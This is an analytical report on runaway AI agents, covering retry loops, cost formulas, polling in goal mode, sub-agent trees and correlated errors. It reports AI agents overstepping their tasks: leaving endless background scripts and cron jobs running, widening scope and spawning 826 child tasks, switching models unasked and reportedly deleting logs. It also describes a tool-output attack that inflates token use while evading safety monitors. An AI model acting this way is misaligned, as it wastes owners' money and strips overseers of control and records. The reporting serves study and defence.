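Chen and colleagues examined 255 bug reports from Codex, Gemini CLI and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI, all involving failures that depended on a particular model output. They classified 33 as retry loops, in which the agent repeated the same or an equivalent action until it reached a limit or the user stopped it. Of these, 18 came from Gemini CLI and 11 from Codex.

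In a typical case, a user asked Gemini CLI to edit a file. Its editing tool replaces one passage with another, and the old passage has to match the file exactly. The model supplied a passage that didn't match, so the tool reported no occurrences. The agent reread the file, tried another edit with the same problem, and kept repeating this until it reached the iteration limit or the user closed the session.

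Whether a bad tool call causes a loop depends partly on how the scaffold handles the error. LangChain often raises it as a program error, and 11 of its 12 reports about unexpected tool arguments were crashes. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so it can try again, and 13 of its 29 such reports were retry loops. Returning the error is usually the better design because the model may correct its mistake, but some runs that would have crashed loop instead and keep costing money.

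These counts don't show how often each product loops. The researchers selected reports that had attracted enough discussion, using different thresholds for different projects, and many users never file a report.

### Processes that outlive the conversation

IAL-Scan assumes that the agent's code is fixed before anyone uses it. But an agent with shell access can write new code during a run, including a loop that keeps going after the run ends.

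In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe loops with no effective stopping limit, which they observed in February 2026. They set up agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory, scheduling and other tools. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with email, a Discord account and unrestricted shell access. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

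One researcher tried four times to trap an agent called Ash in a loop. In the first attempt, Ash had to check its files until nothing had changed. It waited about three minutes, found no new changes and stopped.

The second request was designed as a trap. It asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file for staleness, so each check would change the file being checked. Ash wrote two endlessly looping background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly mentioned wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

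By the scaffold's criteria, this run ended normally because the model gave a final answer. A turn limit would not have stopped the scripts, since they needed no further model calls. They used the server's processing time but did not add to the token bill.

A scheduled job can also add to the bill if it starts the agent every time it runs. In the fourth attempt, the researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. Flux also created a cron job, a task that the computer runs on a schedule, to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. If such a job called a model every five minutes, it would make 288 calls a day even when there were no messages.

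According to early accounts, the exchange between Ash and Flux lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. According to the web version of the study, it lasted about one hour, on February 8, after which the agents stopped their own relay jobs. Even in the longer version, the whole exchange used fewer tokens than the average single request from Steinberger's agents.

Before these tests, some agents had appeared to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later emerged that a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to write more. That incident inspired the deliberate relay but wasn't an endless loop itself.

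The relay is therefore mixed evidence. The two agents stopped without being told to, but only after they had started designing a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. OpenClaw's scheduled jobs also often failed to run before an upgrade on February 10, so the exchange might have lasted longer on a more reliable system.

Ordinary requests caused problems too. The team told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. The repetition happened across checks, so a limit on each check wouldn't have helped. An agent can send one unnecessary reply per check and stay within any reasonable limit. The team eventually solved the problem by restricting the agent to unread email.

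Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often such failures occur. They gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw's default settings allow and ignored its advice against letting untrusted people message an agent. They also designed the file-monitoring request to have no natural end, and a human programmer might have written an endless script for it too. A careful programmer would probably have added an expiry date or told the owner how to turn the script off.

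Stopping the agent may not stop what it started. In a Codex bug described by Chen and colleagues, a shell command started a second process and then timed out. Codex killed the main process, but the second one survived and kept the output channel open, so Codex kept waiting for it to finish. Remote operations can also keep running after a local timeout, and *FAOPs* points out that the timeout doesn't limit their cost. An owner who closes the chat after a runaway still has to check for background processes, scheduled jobs and remote tasks.

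## How retries, waiting and growing context raise the cost

Each turn of a looping agent usually costs more than the one before, because the model processes a longer history. In the example below, 100 useless turns consume about 41 times as many input tokens as 10.

### The bill for one looping agent

Suppose the context starts at c tokens and each turn adds g more. Turn 1 reads c tokens, turn 2 reads c + g, turn 3 reads c + 2g, and turn n reads c + (n − 1)g. Over the whole run, the model reads the starting context n times. It also reads 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (n − 1) additions of g tokens, and that sum equals n(n − 1)/2. The total is therefore

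```
input tokens read in n turns = nc + g × n(n − 1)/2
```

Let the instructions, tool list and first few files take up 20,000 tokens, and let each tool call and its result add 2,000.

| Turns | Context on the last turn | Input tokens read in total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 38,000 | 290,000 |
| 25 | 68,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 218,000 | 11.9 million |
| 200 | 418,000 | 43.8 million |

Going from 100 turns to 200 multiplies the total by 3.7. After turn 21, the second half of the formula is larger than the first, and the total then grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The agent reads 218,000 tokens on turn 100 and 220,000 on turn 101, an increase of less than 1%. CNCF's *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), an article from a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a looping agent as burning tokens "geometrically", but that would mean each turn used a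 fixed multiple of the previous turn's tokens.

The number of tokens read depends heavily on how much each turn adds to the context. If a stuck agent repeats a short command and gets a one-line error, adding 100 tokens each time, it reads 2.5 million tokens over 100 turns. If each attempt prints a 10,000-token log, it reads 51.5 million, provided the context window can hold it all.

The web-agent company TinyFish points out that small context windows used to stop such runs by accident, because the provider returned an error when the window filled up. In the 2,000-token example, a 200,000-token window is full on turn 91, after the model has read 10 million tokens. A one-million-token window is full on turn 491, after the model has read 250 million. TinyFish also mentions a setting in the code editor Cursor that raises the limit on tool calls from 25 to 200. By the formula, eight times as many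 turns can use 40 times as many tokens.

### What caching and compaction change

Providers rarely charge agents full price for all that rereading, because they can store the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. If the next request starts with exactly the same tokens, the model processes only the new part from scratch. OpenAI charges 10% of the normal rate for this cached input, according to *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, an analysis by the small software company Relux Works.

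With perfect caching, each of the 218,000 tokens in the 100-turn run's final context is billed once at full price, and the other 11.7 million input tokens are billed at a tenth of that price. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, caching cuts the input bill from $59.50 to $6.93 for 100 turns and from $219 to $23.78 for 200. Both bills fall by almost 90%, but doubling the number of turns still multiplies the bill by 3.4.

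Compaction, which replaces old history with a summary, makes the cost grow roughly linearly with the number of turns, because it caps how much each turn can read. Suppose the scaffold compacts the context to 40,000 tokens whenever it reaches 120,000. The context then takes 40 turns to fill up again, and the average turn reads about 79,000 tokens however long the run lasts. Including the calls that write the summaries, 100 turns read about 7.3 million tokens and 200 turns about 15.5 million.

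A compacted history no longer starts with the same tokens as the last request, so most of the next call misses the cache. Compaction also keeps the context window from filling up, which would otherwise have ended the loop. At one turn every ten seconds, the agent in this example would read about 700 million tokens a day for as long as someone kept paying for it.

### Retries inside retries

The formula counts the turns of one loop, but a single turn can include many attempts. Suppose a sub-agent needs an exchange rate from a service that is down, and every layer of software tries three times before it reports failure. The network library sends three requests. The tool's code calls the library three times, which makes 9 requests. The scaffold runs the tool three times, for 27, and the sub-agent's model calls the tool three times, for 81. The main agent starts the sub-agent three times, so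 the service receives 243 requests.

If each of k layers makes up to a attempts, the bottom step can run up to a^k times, here 3^5 = 243, even though three attempts at any one layer looks reasonable. The token bill can also look normal, because only 9 of the attempts were tool calls by a model. But if the bottom step is itself a model call and a checker keeps rejecting its output, the owner pays for all 243 calls.

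The maximum applies only when every request fails. If each request had an even chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the same five layers would send two requests on average. Layered retries therefore add little traffic when the failures are random glitches, but they add a lot during an outage, when the service is least able to handle it.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

DZone's *How Retry Storms Crash API-Led Systems* describes how retries worsen a slowdown in ordinary business software. A slow service causes timeouts, the callers retry, traffic triples, and the service slows down further.

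This can continue after the original fault is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named the pattern and proposed a framework for it. Under the paper's definition, which Brooker (2021) quotes in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, a trigger pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the trigger is removed. The definition applies to systems that can't control how much work arrives.

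*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a worked example. A service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. A background task cuts its capacity to 600, so a few requests time out. Callers send them again, and the load climbs to 1,400. When the background task finishes, capacity returns to 1,000, which is enough for the original 700 requests but not for the 1,400 now arriving each second. The queue keeps growing, so the service wastes capacity on many requests whose callers have already given up, and those callers retry too.

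Repairing the original fault doesn't help at this point. Someone has to bring the load below 1,000, for example by turning off retries. Brooker says metastability is an important reason why turning a system off and on again works so well.

Huang and colleagues attribute 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to failures of this kind. Such failures are still rare. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Amazon researchers write that the usual protective mechanisms prevent or soften the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. In the exceptions, a protective mechanism, such as a retry, keeps the failure going.

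None of these studies is about AI agents, but agents could easily generate the load they describe. A person who gets an error page may try again later, while an agent with no retry limit can retry every few seconds all night. When the service recovers, the agent's context still contains the failed calls, which may make further failed calls more likely.

### Paying to wait

An agent can run up a large bill even when nothing fails. It often has to wait for something, such as a build, a set of tests or another agent. If the scaffold can wake it when the job is done, waiting takes one model call. Otherwise the agent has to poll, or check repeatedly, and every check rereads the context. With a context of 240,000 tokens, one notification uses 240,000 input tokens. Over an hour, checking every five minutes uses 2.9 million, and checking every 17 seconds uses about 51 million.

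The last of these is close to what Relux Works reported in September 2026 about goal mode in Codex, where the user sets an objective and Codex keeps starting new turns to pursue it. OpenAI says Codex can work in this mode for multiple hours without input, and that there are commands to pause or clear the goal.

At Relux Works, a main agent was waiting for the agents it had started. While it waited, goal mode restarted the model 173 times in 48 minutes, about once every 17 seconds. Each time, the model reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. The run stopped only when the model's provider refused further requests.

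The company traced this to three features of Codex version 0.154. Goal mode restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. It treated the agent as waiting only if the agent had just checked a live process. And Codex provided its pause tool by default only to GPT-6 Astra, which this agent wasn't using. Together, these features left the agent able to do little except check again.

Relux Works then went through its archive of 3,808 Codex sessions from July to September. The 52 sessions with goal mode on accounted for half of the 59.2 billion input tokens. An hour of waiting used between 83 million and 188 million tokens. About 98% of the input in the archive came from the cache, so at OpenAI's prices for outside developers it would cost roughly 12% of the full rate. At the $5 price used above, an hour of waiting would still cost $50 to $113.

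The explanation of the mechanism is easier to trust than the token totals. Relux Works links its claims about goal mode to Codex's public source code, so anyone can check them, but the token counts come from one company's unpublished logs. Not all of that half is waste, either. Sessions with goal mode averaged about 570 million input tokens, compared with about 8 million for the rest, but people choose goal mode for long jobs, which would use more tokens anyway.

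After a discussion on Reddit, Relux Works also withdrew its claim that cached tokens seemed to count in full toward the limits of a ChatGPT subscription. The company used up the weekly allowance of a $200 plan fifteen times over the summer, typically within a day. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of that was polling, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it converts tokens into those limits.

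OpenAI had anticipated a simpler version of the problem. According to gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026), a second-hand summary from May, Codex doesn't automatically start another turn if the last one made no tool call. But a status check is a tool call, so this rule doesn't stop an agent that keeps polling. The pause tool for GPT-6 Astra looks like a better fix, and Relux Works found that users could turn it on for other models through a configuration file. Relux Works had not yet tested this workaround at scale, and on September 11 it said the underlying problem was still present.

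### Tools that prolong the work on purpose

Goal mode wasted tokens by accident, but an attacker can also waste them deliberately. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by changing only the text that tools show to the model. An altered tool presented each call as one step in a longer procedure, encouraged long outputs, and returned the real answer at the end. The user still got a correct result but paid much more for it.

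In tests of six models on two sets of tasks, the largest increase was for Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 tokens per task instead of 87, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was about 65-fold. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560, and other work on the same hardware ran at about half its normal speed.

The figure of 658 counts output tokens and comes from one model on one set of tasks, where the normal answer was very short. At an illustrative $10 per million output tokens, the cost of a task would rise from a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. A single user might never notice that increase, but it would matter to a service that handles a million such tasks. The figure also leaves out the cost of rereading. The attack used about six tool calls per task. By the formula above, if each call added 9,500 tokens, the model would read about 200,000 extra input tokens.

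Success rates fell somewhat under attack. Llama 3.3 completed 98.1% of one set of tasks with the normal tools. With the attack in place, the attack worked and the answer was still correct in 96.2% of tasks. For a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's outputs, the figures on the other set were 95.4% and 76.3%. Some of that gap may come from tasks in which the agent succeeded but the attack didn't work.

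Safety monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs because each step looked necessary for the job. Caps on tokens or tool calls limited the cost but didn't detect the attack, and the agent tended to use up whatever the cap allowed. A 20-turn limit would not have prevented six calls.

The experiments all ran in a simulator, on simple tasks that needed one tool each, with models from 2025 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues did not test commercial agents, so it is unknown how well the attack would work on current ones.

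### The $47,000 loop

Articles about runaway agents often cite two agents that talked to each other for 11 days and ran up a bill of $47,000. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* lists the original source as a post by an engineer, Teja Kusireddy, in the online publication Towards AI. The news site Tech Startups repeated the story on November 14, 2025, according to Goryachev, who also retells it.

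ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the post. Four agents built with LangChain researched market data for users. One asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had a rule for ending the exchange. Weekly costs rose from $127 to $891, then $6,240, then $18,400.

Those four figures add up to $25,658. Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, attributes the remaining $21,342 of the $47,000 to infrastructure and computing, without giving evidence. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* hides the gap by adding $47,000 to the end of the weekly series, as if it were the next figure.

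The total is possible. If the agents exchanged a message every ten seconds and each call read 165,000 tokens at $3 per million, 11 days would cost about $47,000. The weekly pattern is harder to explain. The reported costs rose sevenfold from the first week to the second and sevenfold again in the third. At one message every ten seconds, the context in the earlier example would fill a 200,000-token window in about 15 minutes, after which the run would either end or cost about the same every day. One loop therefore probably couldn't produce those increases, though growing use or a series of separate loops could. An 11-day loop also can't overlap with all four weeks.

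Retellings have also added details to the story. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, notes that the original mentions only "four LangChain agents", and that their roles as researcher, analyst, verifier and summarizer come from Tech Startups. Okodi admits that the names are illustrative, but PolicyLayer and Goryachev present an analyzer and a verifier as fact. Anhaia also quotes, without giving a source, a message about clarifying "section 3.2" that the verifier supposedly kept sending. In ZenML's summary, the team had no real-time cost monitoring and didn't notice the loop, while in TinyFish's version it reportedly had monitoring and could see the problem but couldn't stop it.

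Many of the people telling the story have something to sell. ZenML warns that the original post also promotes GetOnStack, a platform for running agents safely. Okodi is building a monitoring product, PolicyLayer sells limits on tool calls, and Anhaia's article ends with an advertisement for a book on agents. The story may still be true, but they have a reason to repeat a dramatic number without checking it.

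The $47,000 figure comes only from Kusireddy's published account, which others copied. The longer retellings add no invoice, log or second witness. PolicyLayer looked for a named corporate victim or a conventional post-mortem and found neither, though it still thinks the figure is genuine. The mechanism is plausible, since Hou and colleagues found unlimited conversations of this kind in public code.

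A smaller loss is better sourced. In the Fortune article *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, head of the software company Maxio, checked a usage dashboard during dinner and found that an agent had wasted $1,000 worth of tokens on a weekend coding project. This loss is also self-reported, but a journalist published it with the names of the person and the company. Jenkins saw the waste on a dashboard, while Kusireddy's team reportedly learned of its loop from the bill. Microsoft's *TokenOps* points out that bills lag behind the run.

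## Sub-agents that start more sub-agents

Delegation can multiply the cost of a runaway, because each sub-agent has its own context to fill and its own chance of getting stuck.

### How one agent starts another

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make an online shop show prices in euros as well as dollars. The context includes a tool for starting agents and some instructions on when to use it. The model could search the shop's tests itself. Instead it outputs a tool call:

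```
spawn_agent
    task_name:  currency_tests
    message:    Find every test that assumes prices in dollars.
                Return file names and line numbers. Don't edit anything.
    fork_turns: none
```

The arguments here are the ones Codex uses. *Codex Source Dive (III)*, a walk through the program's source code, explains what the scaffold does with them. The scaffold builds the child's settings from the parent's current ones, so the child works in the same directory and needs a person's approval for the same actions. Sharing the directory matters because a child that tested a different copy of the shop would report on the wrong code. The child also gets a name that records its place in the tree, here `/root/currency_tests`. The last argument controls whether the child receives none of the parent's history, the last few turns or all of it.

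The child then runs the ordinary agent loop. When it finishes, its final message goes into a mailbox for the parent. The parent can wait for that message or carry on with other work. It can also send the child more work later, because the child keeps its context.

OpenAI offers outside developers a similar feature. Its guide lists six actions: starting an agent, sending it a message, assigning it more work, waiting for it, interrupting it, and listing every agent in the tree. All the agents in a tree share one model and one set of tools.

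Sub-agents can all delegate too. The child in the example might find 3,000 tests, too many for one context, and start `/root/currency_tests/payments` and `/root/currency_tests/refunds`. Each of those could start more sub-agents. OpenAI's guide shows such a grandchild and sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of agents. By default, only three sub-agents can be active at once, which slows the tree's growth but doesn't limit its final size.

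An agent with shell access may not need the delegation tool to start sub-agents. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, a developer's article that draws on Codex bug reports, describes a model that started new Codex processes from the command line. The model's stated reason was that the normal delegation interface "does not provide those guarantees as precisely". Agents started this way might not appear in the parent agent's list of sub-agents.

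### Wide trees and deep trees

If every agent starts b others, and this continues for d levels below the first agent, the tree contains

```
1 + b + b^2 + ... + b^d = (b^(d+1) - 1)/(b - 1) agents
```

With b = 3 and d = 4, that is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121.

A single agent that starts 120 sub-agents directly also produces 121 agents. This is wide fan-out, which differs from recursion, where sub-agents start their own sub-agents. In the wide tree, one model made all 120 requests with the earlier ones in its context, and stopping that agent prevents any more. In the recursive tree, 40 agents each requested three sub-agents, which would look reasonable to anyone reviewing a single request. If the owner stops only the first agent, the other 39 may keep starting sub-agents.

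Small changes also affect the total number of agents far more when spawning is recursive. If every agent in the deep tree starts four others instead of three, the total rises from 121 to 341. Adding one more level while keeping three per agent raises it from 121 to 364. In the wide tree, one more request adds only one agent.

A large number of agents is not evidence of recursion. At least 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the break-in wasn't a recursive cascade.

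### When each agent starts one more on average

Real agents don't all start the same number of others. Most will start none. A branching process is a simple model of this, in which each agent starts a random number of others, with an average of m. The first agent starts m on average, those start m² between them, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

```
1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + ... = 1/(1 - m)
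```

From 1 upward, the sum has no finite value.

As an example, let each agent either start three others or do the work alone.

| Chance that an agent delegates | m | Expected number of agents |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 33% | 0.99 | 100 |
| 40% | 1.2 | no finite value |

Going from 30% to 33% multiplies the expected total by ten. A slightly different prompt could plausibly cause a rise of three percentage points, which would be hard to notice in testing.

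Individual runs also vary widely around these averages. At 30%, seven runs in ten never start a sub-agent, while the others average 31 agents. At 40%, about 82% of runs end by themselves, but the rest would grow forever unless something outside the tree stopped them. A developer could therefore test such an agent several times, see nothing odd, and conclude that it was safe.

The formula assumes that every agent has the same m, that agents decide independently, and that nothing stops the tree's growth early. Real agents violate all three assumptions, so the formula's result can be too high or too low.

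Good delegation divides a job into smaller jobs. A sub-agent that only has to check one file has little to delegate, so m should fall with depth, and the tree can stop growing quickly even if the first agent started fifty others. But m may not fall if sub-agents inherit their parent's history, including an instruction to work in parallel, and it may rise if each agent finds extra work nobody asked for.

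Agents don't behave independently when they share a problem. If a database goes down, every sub-agent that needs it fails at about the same time, and every parent may start replacements. A tree that had been shrinking could then start to grow.

Real trees also run into limits on depth, money or computing power. With m = 1.2 and no more than four levels below the first agent, the expected total is only 7.4 agents. The infinite value assumes no such limits, so it is best read as a warning that the agents' own behavior won't reliably end the run.

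Measuring m from a single run is difficult. Every agent in a finished tree except the first is a sub-agent, so the average number started per agent is always just below 1, whether or not the run was healthy. A developer would have to compare many runs, level by level. Codex records which agent started which, so the data should exist, but none of the incident reports below includes it.

### Fifty sub-agents for a simple query

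The best-known case of over-delegation comes from Anthropic's own June 2025 account of the research feature in Claude, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *Anthropic*. A lead agent plans the research, starts sub-agents that search in parallel, and combines their results. Early versions made mistakes such as starting 50 sub-agents for simple queries and searching endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The agents also distracted each other with too many updates.

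This looks like wide fan-out, because one lead agent hands out the work and the quoted passages don't mention sub-agents starting sub-agents of their own.

Anthropic relied mainly on better prompts to fix the problem. It instructed the lead agent to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. One published prompt directs the lead agent to start several sub-agents at once, typically three, unless the query is straightforward. Clear boundaries also help a sub-agent determine when it has finished.

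The passages include no figures for how often the mistake occurred before or after the change. A prompt can only change how likely the mistake is. In the branching example, a prompt that lowers the chance of delegating from 33% to 30% cuts the expected total from 100 agents to 10, but a new model that responds to the same prompt slightly differently could undo the improvement.

Delegation uses many tokens even when it works. In Anthropic's data, single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By those figures, a multi-agent run uses almost four times as many tokens as a single-agent run, although people probably gave the multi-agent system harder questions. But a lead agent on Claude Opus 4 with sub-agents on Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. One task was to identify all the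 board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which the single agent failed to do with slow, one-at-a-time searches.

### Ultra delegates without a request

Codex used to restrict sub-agents more tightly. OpenAI's *Subagents*, documentation from the GPT-5.4 period, states that Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. By default, those sub-agents couldn't start their own. The page advised users to keep that default because a higher depth limit could turn broad instructions to delegate into "repeated fan-out".

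On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public with a new setting called Ultra. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that Ultra coordinates four agents in parallel by default and uses more tokens to get stronger results sooner. According to OpenAI's later documentation, ChatGPT can delegate on its own at this setting when parallel work would clearly help, but at most other settings it delegates only when asked. That documentation no longer lists the depth limit among the settings, though Codex may still have one.

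The same documentation still calls for a direct request or a standing instruction in the project before Codex starts sub-agents on a user's own computer, but users describe looser behavior. Willison (2026), in *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, describes Ultra as the mode in which Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, makes "aggressive use of sub-agents".

Willison was happy with the game Codex built on Ultra, which was much better than the one Claude Fable 5 had built from the same prompt about thieving raccoons. The gain on benchmarks was smaller. Ultra raised Sol's score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, which tests searching for obscure facts. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* estimates that a four-agent session uses 6 to 12 times as many tokens as an ordinary one, but it takes the figure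 from a website about token costs and gives no measurements.

OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes the model as very good at judging how many sub-agents to start and when. It offers no data for this, and it also suggests that developers tell the model when to delegate so that the extra tokens go to tasks that benefit. Reports from users who disagree are no better as evidence, because people rarely post on forums when the model starts a sensible number of sub-agents.

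### Children that inherit long histories and expensive models

Some complaints about Ultra concern how many tokens each sub-agent uses rather than how many sub-agents there are. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user let Codex run overnight in an old session with a long history and woke up with 4% of the allowance left. The user's wife had run the same setup in a new session. The two runs started almost the same number of sub-agents, 360 and 352, but the run with the long history used 2.6 times as many tokens.

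Another user in the thread had Codex look through its own source code and found a likely cause. Unless the parent asks for something narrower, `fork_turns` defaults to "all", so each child starts with most of the parent's conversation. (The program filters out some material, such as the parent's reasoning.)

The size of the difference is plausible. A sub-agent that starts with 20,000 tokens, adds 2,000 per turn and runs for 50 turns reads about 3.5 million tokens. If it also inherits 110,000 tokens of history, it reads about 9 million, or 2.6 times as many. But the parent in the old session had to reread its own history too, so the sub-agents weren't responsible for the whole gap. The comparison was also uncontrolled and came from two household computers.

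A sub-agent can also inherit the wrong model from its parent. In *Issue where ChatGPT Codex sub-agents inherit the parent model*, a user had configured sub-agents to run on Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, while the parent ran on Sol. The allowance ran out almost instantly. The user had Codex check the logs, but they didn't record which model the sub-agents had used. Codex then started a sub-agent whose configuration file specified Luna, under a parent running on Terra, the mid-priced model. This time the log showed that the sub-agent had also run on Terra.

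The check covered one configured sub-agent on one computer, but it relied on a log entry, which is better evidence than a model's answer about what it is. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* summarizes a bug report of the same fault with Sol Ultra as the parent. At the launch prices, Sol costs five times as much per token as Luna. A sub-agent that inherited both the long history described above and Sol instead of Luna would cost about 13 times what its owner expected.

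Inheriting Ultra could also make the tree larger. A child on Ultra can delegate without being asked, so m is less likely to fall from one level to the next. One user in the forum thread recommended giving children the Max setting, which allows as much reasoning without the unprompted delegation. Later versions of Codex let users choose a default model and reasoning level for all sub-agents.

### The run with 826 child tasks

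*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a Codex run on July 10, 2026, the day after Ultra's release. A user asked Codex to check the interface of one part of a product, in a session using GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning. Codex reportedly created 826 child tasks, switched to GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultra, and ran up an estimated $78,000 in token costs before anyone noticed.

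The job began as a check of the interface and spread to the server software, the login system, usage metering, security hardening, audits, certification and release work. Cross reports that nobody had to confirm the change of model or the new tasks, and that the user had set no spending limit.

Cross's article is the only known source for this account. It dates the public disclosure to September 26, but neither the user's original post nor any response from OpenAI to this case has been found. Some background details match other records. The Codex version Cross names, 0.144.0-alpha.4, also appears in the logs from the Luna check on July 11, so it was in use at the time, though anyone who had Codex installed would have known the version number.

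Cross calls the $78,000 an estimate and mentions "local token counters", which keep counts on the user's computer, so the figure is almost certainly not a bill. One group of 104 tasks recorded 147.9 billion tokens. That many tokens would cost $73,950 at Sol's launch price for cached input, which was 50 cents per million, or $739,500 at the full input price. The estimate therefore looks like local counts multiplied by list prices, with nearly everything counted as cached. If so, the other 722 tasks either cost about $4,000 altogether or aren't in the total.

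The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. The spending on Steinberger's dashboard, which Tom's Hardware reported, averaged about $2.16 per million tokens. At that price, 147.9 billion tokens would cost about $320,000. Steinberger's agents mostly used a different model, so this figure doesn't correct the earlier estimate, but it shows that a token count alone is a poor guide to cost. A subscriber might have paid much less than any of these amounts.

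A user in another forum thread, *GPT-5.6*, also made a mistake with this kind of data. The user found 9.31 billion tokens in local records and described them as billed tokens, but later retracted that claim. Cached text made up 97.9% of the total.

It is also unclear whether the tasks were nested. Cross blames the lack of a limit on recursion depth but gives no example of a child task that started another. A total of 826 is plausible with or without nesting. If each agent started nine others for three levels, there would be 819 sub-agents. A single parent that started two a minute would reach 826 in about seven hours.

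The logs might have settled this, but Cross reports that the agent deleted most of them. The user recovered basic records of about 2,550 older threads, but not their full histories. If those records link parents to children, they could still show the shape of the tree.

The change of model is also odd, because children normally inherit the parent's model, which here was GPT-5.5. Some setting or explicit request must have selected Sol, but Cross doesn't identify it.

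The widening scope is the most believable part, because other users describe it too. In *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, a user gave Codex an overnight job that was meant to be well defined. Its recorded scope grew from 35 file paths to 66, then 69, 73 and 112. The run used more than 80% of the user's weekly allowance and over $700 in extra credits, stopped only at a spending cap, and produced almost no useful work. In its own review, Codex attributed the problem to mixing the work of finding out what the job involved with the work of doing it. Unlike the $78,000, the $700 is credit that the user says was actually spent.

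*The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* summarizes a similar complaint about Ultra. A developer left it to work on a visualization overnight and found in the morning that it had rebuilt the app's lesson generator and progress display, and that the app no longer worked. Neither report shows that the number of agents caused the problem. A single agent can also wander off its task, but a parent agent that can delegate can start another sub-agent for every new idea.

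### One turn, 3.57 billion tokens

Long-lived sub-agents can use billions of tokens without any recursion. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack, November 2026) reported that one prompt kept an agent running for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived "teammates" used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens. The turn used about 45 times as many tokens as the agent's median run, which an earlier post in the same series put at 79.8 million, 97% of them read from the cache.

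This account is better evidence than the story of the 826 tasks because it is first-hand and gives an exact token count. But it comes from only one team, and much of the work may have been useful. A July 2025 report of recursion in Claude Code would be more relevant to runaway trees, but it is weak evidence because its first-hand source hasn't been found.

The 22 teammates used about 106 million tokens each. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 per turn reads that many in total after about 316 turns, which is a moderate pace of one turn every four and a half minutes for 23 hours. For the same 2.34 billion tokens, the team could have run about 680 sub-agents that each started fresh, worked for 50 turns and ended.

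## Many agents making the same mistake at once

Running more agents in parallel raises the expected number of errors as well as the cost. Whether those errors happen one at a time or all at once depends on what the agents have in common.

### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose a company assigns 1,000 agents to tidy up one customer account each, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting something it shouldn't. If the errors are independent, a run will average about one bad deletion. Roughly 37% of runs will have none, another 37% will have exactly one, and about one run in nine million will have ten or more.

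Now suppose the only cause of error is an ambiguous sentence in the instructions, which either all the agents misread or none do. The average is still one bad deletion per run, but nothing goes wrong in 99.9% of runs, and in the other 0.1% the company loses data from all 1,000 accounts.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between any two agents' errors, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then n agents that each fail with probability p produce a number of errors with this standard deviation:

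```
sqrt( n × p × (1 - p) × (1 + (n - 1) × r) )
```

For the company, that is about 1 error when r is 0, 10 when r is 0.1 and 32 when r is 1. With so many agents, even a weak correlation makes bad runs much worse.

When agents make the same mistake together, the damage can exceed what people can repair at once. Support staff can restore one account by hand but may not be able to restore 1,000 on the same morning, although a single script may be able to undo the errors if they are identical. Correlation also makes tests less informative. If 1,000 agents finish a trial without harm, the company learns less about the error rate when they all succeed or fail together, because their results amount to one trial instead of 1,000 independent ones.

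### Why agents make the same mistake

Copies of one model tend to make similar choices when they receive similar text, and an operator who starts 1,000 agents usually gives them all the same instructions. Agents may also work from the same files. If one agent wrongly writes "backup finished" in a shared log, every agent that reads the log may act on that error.

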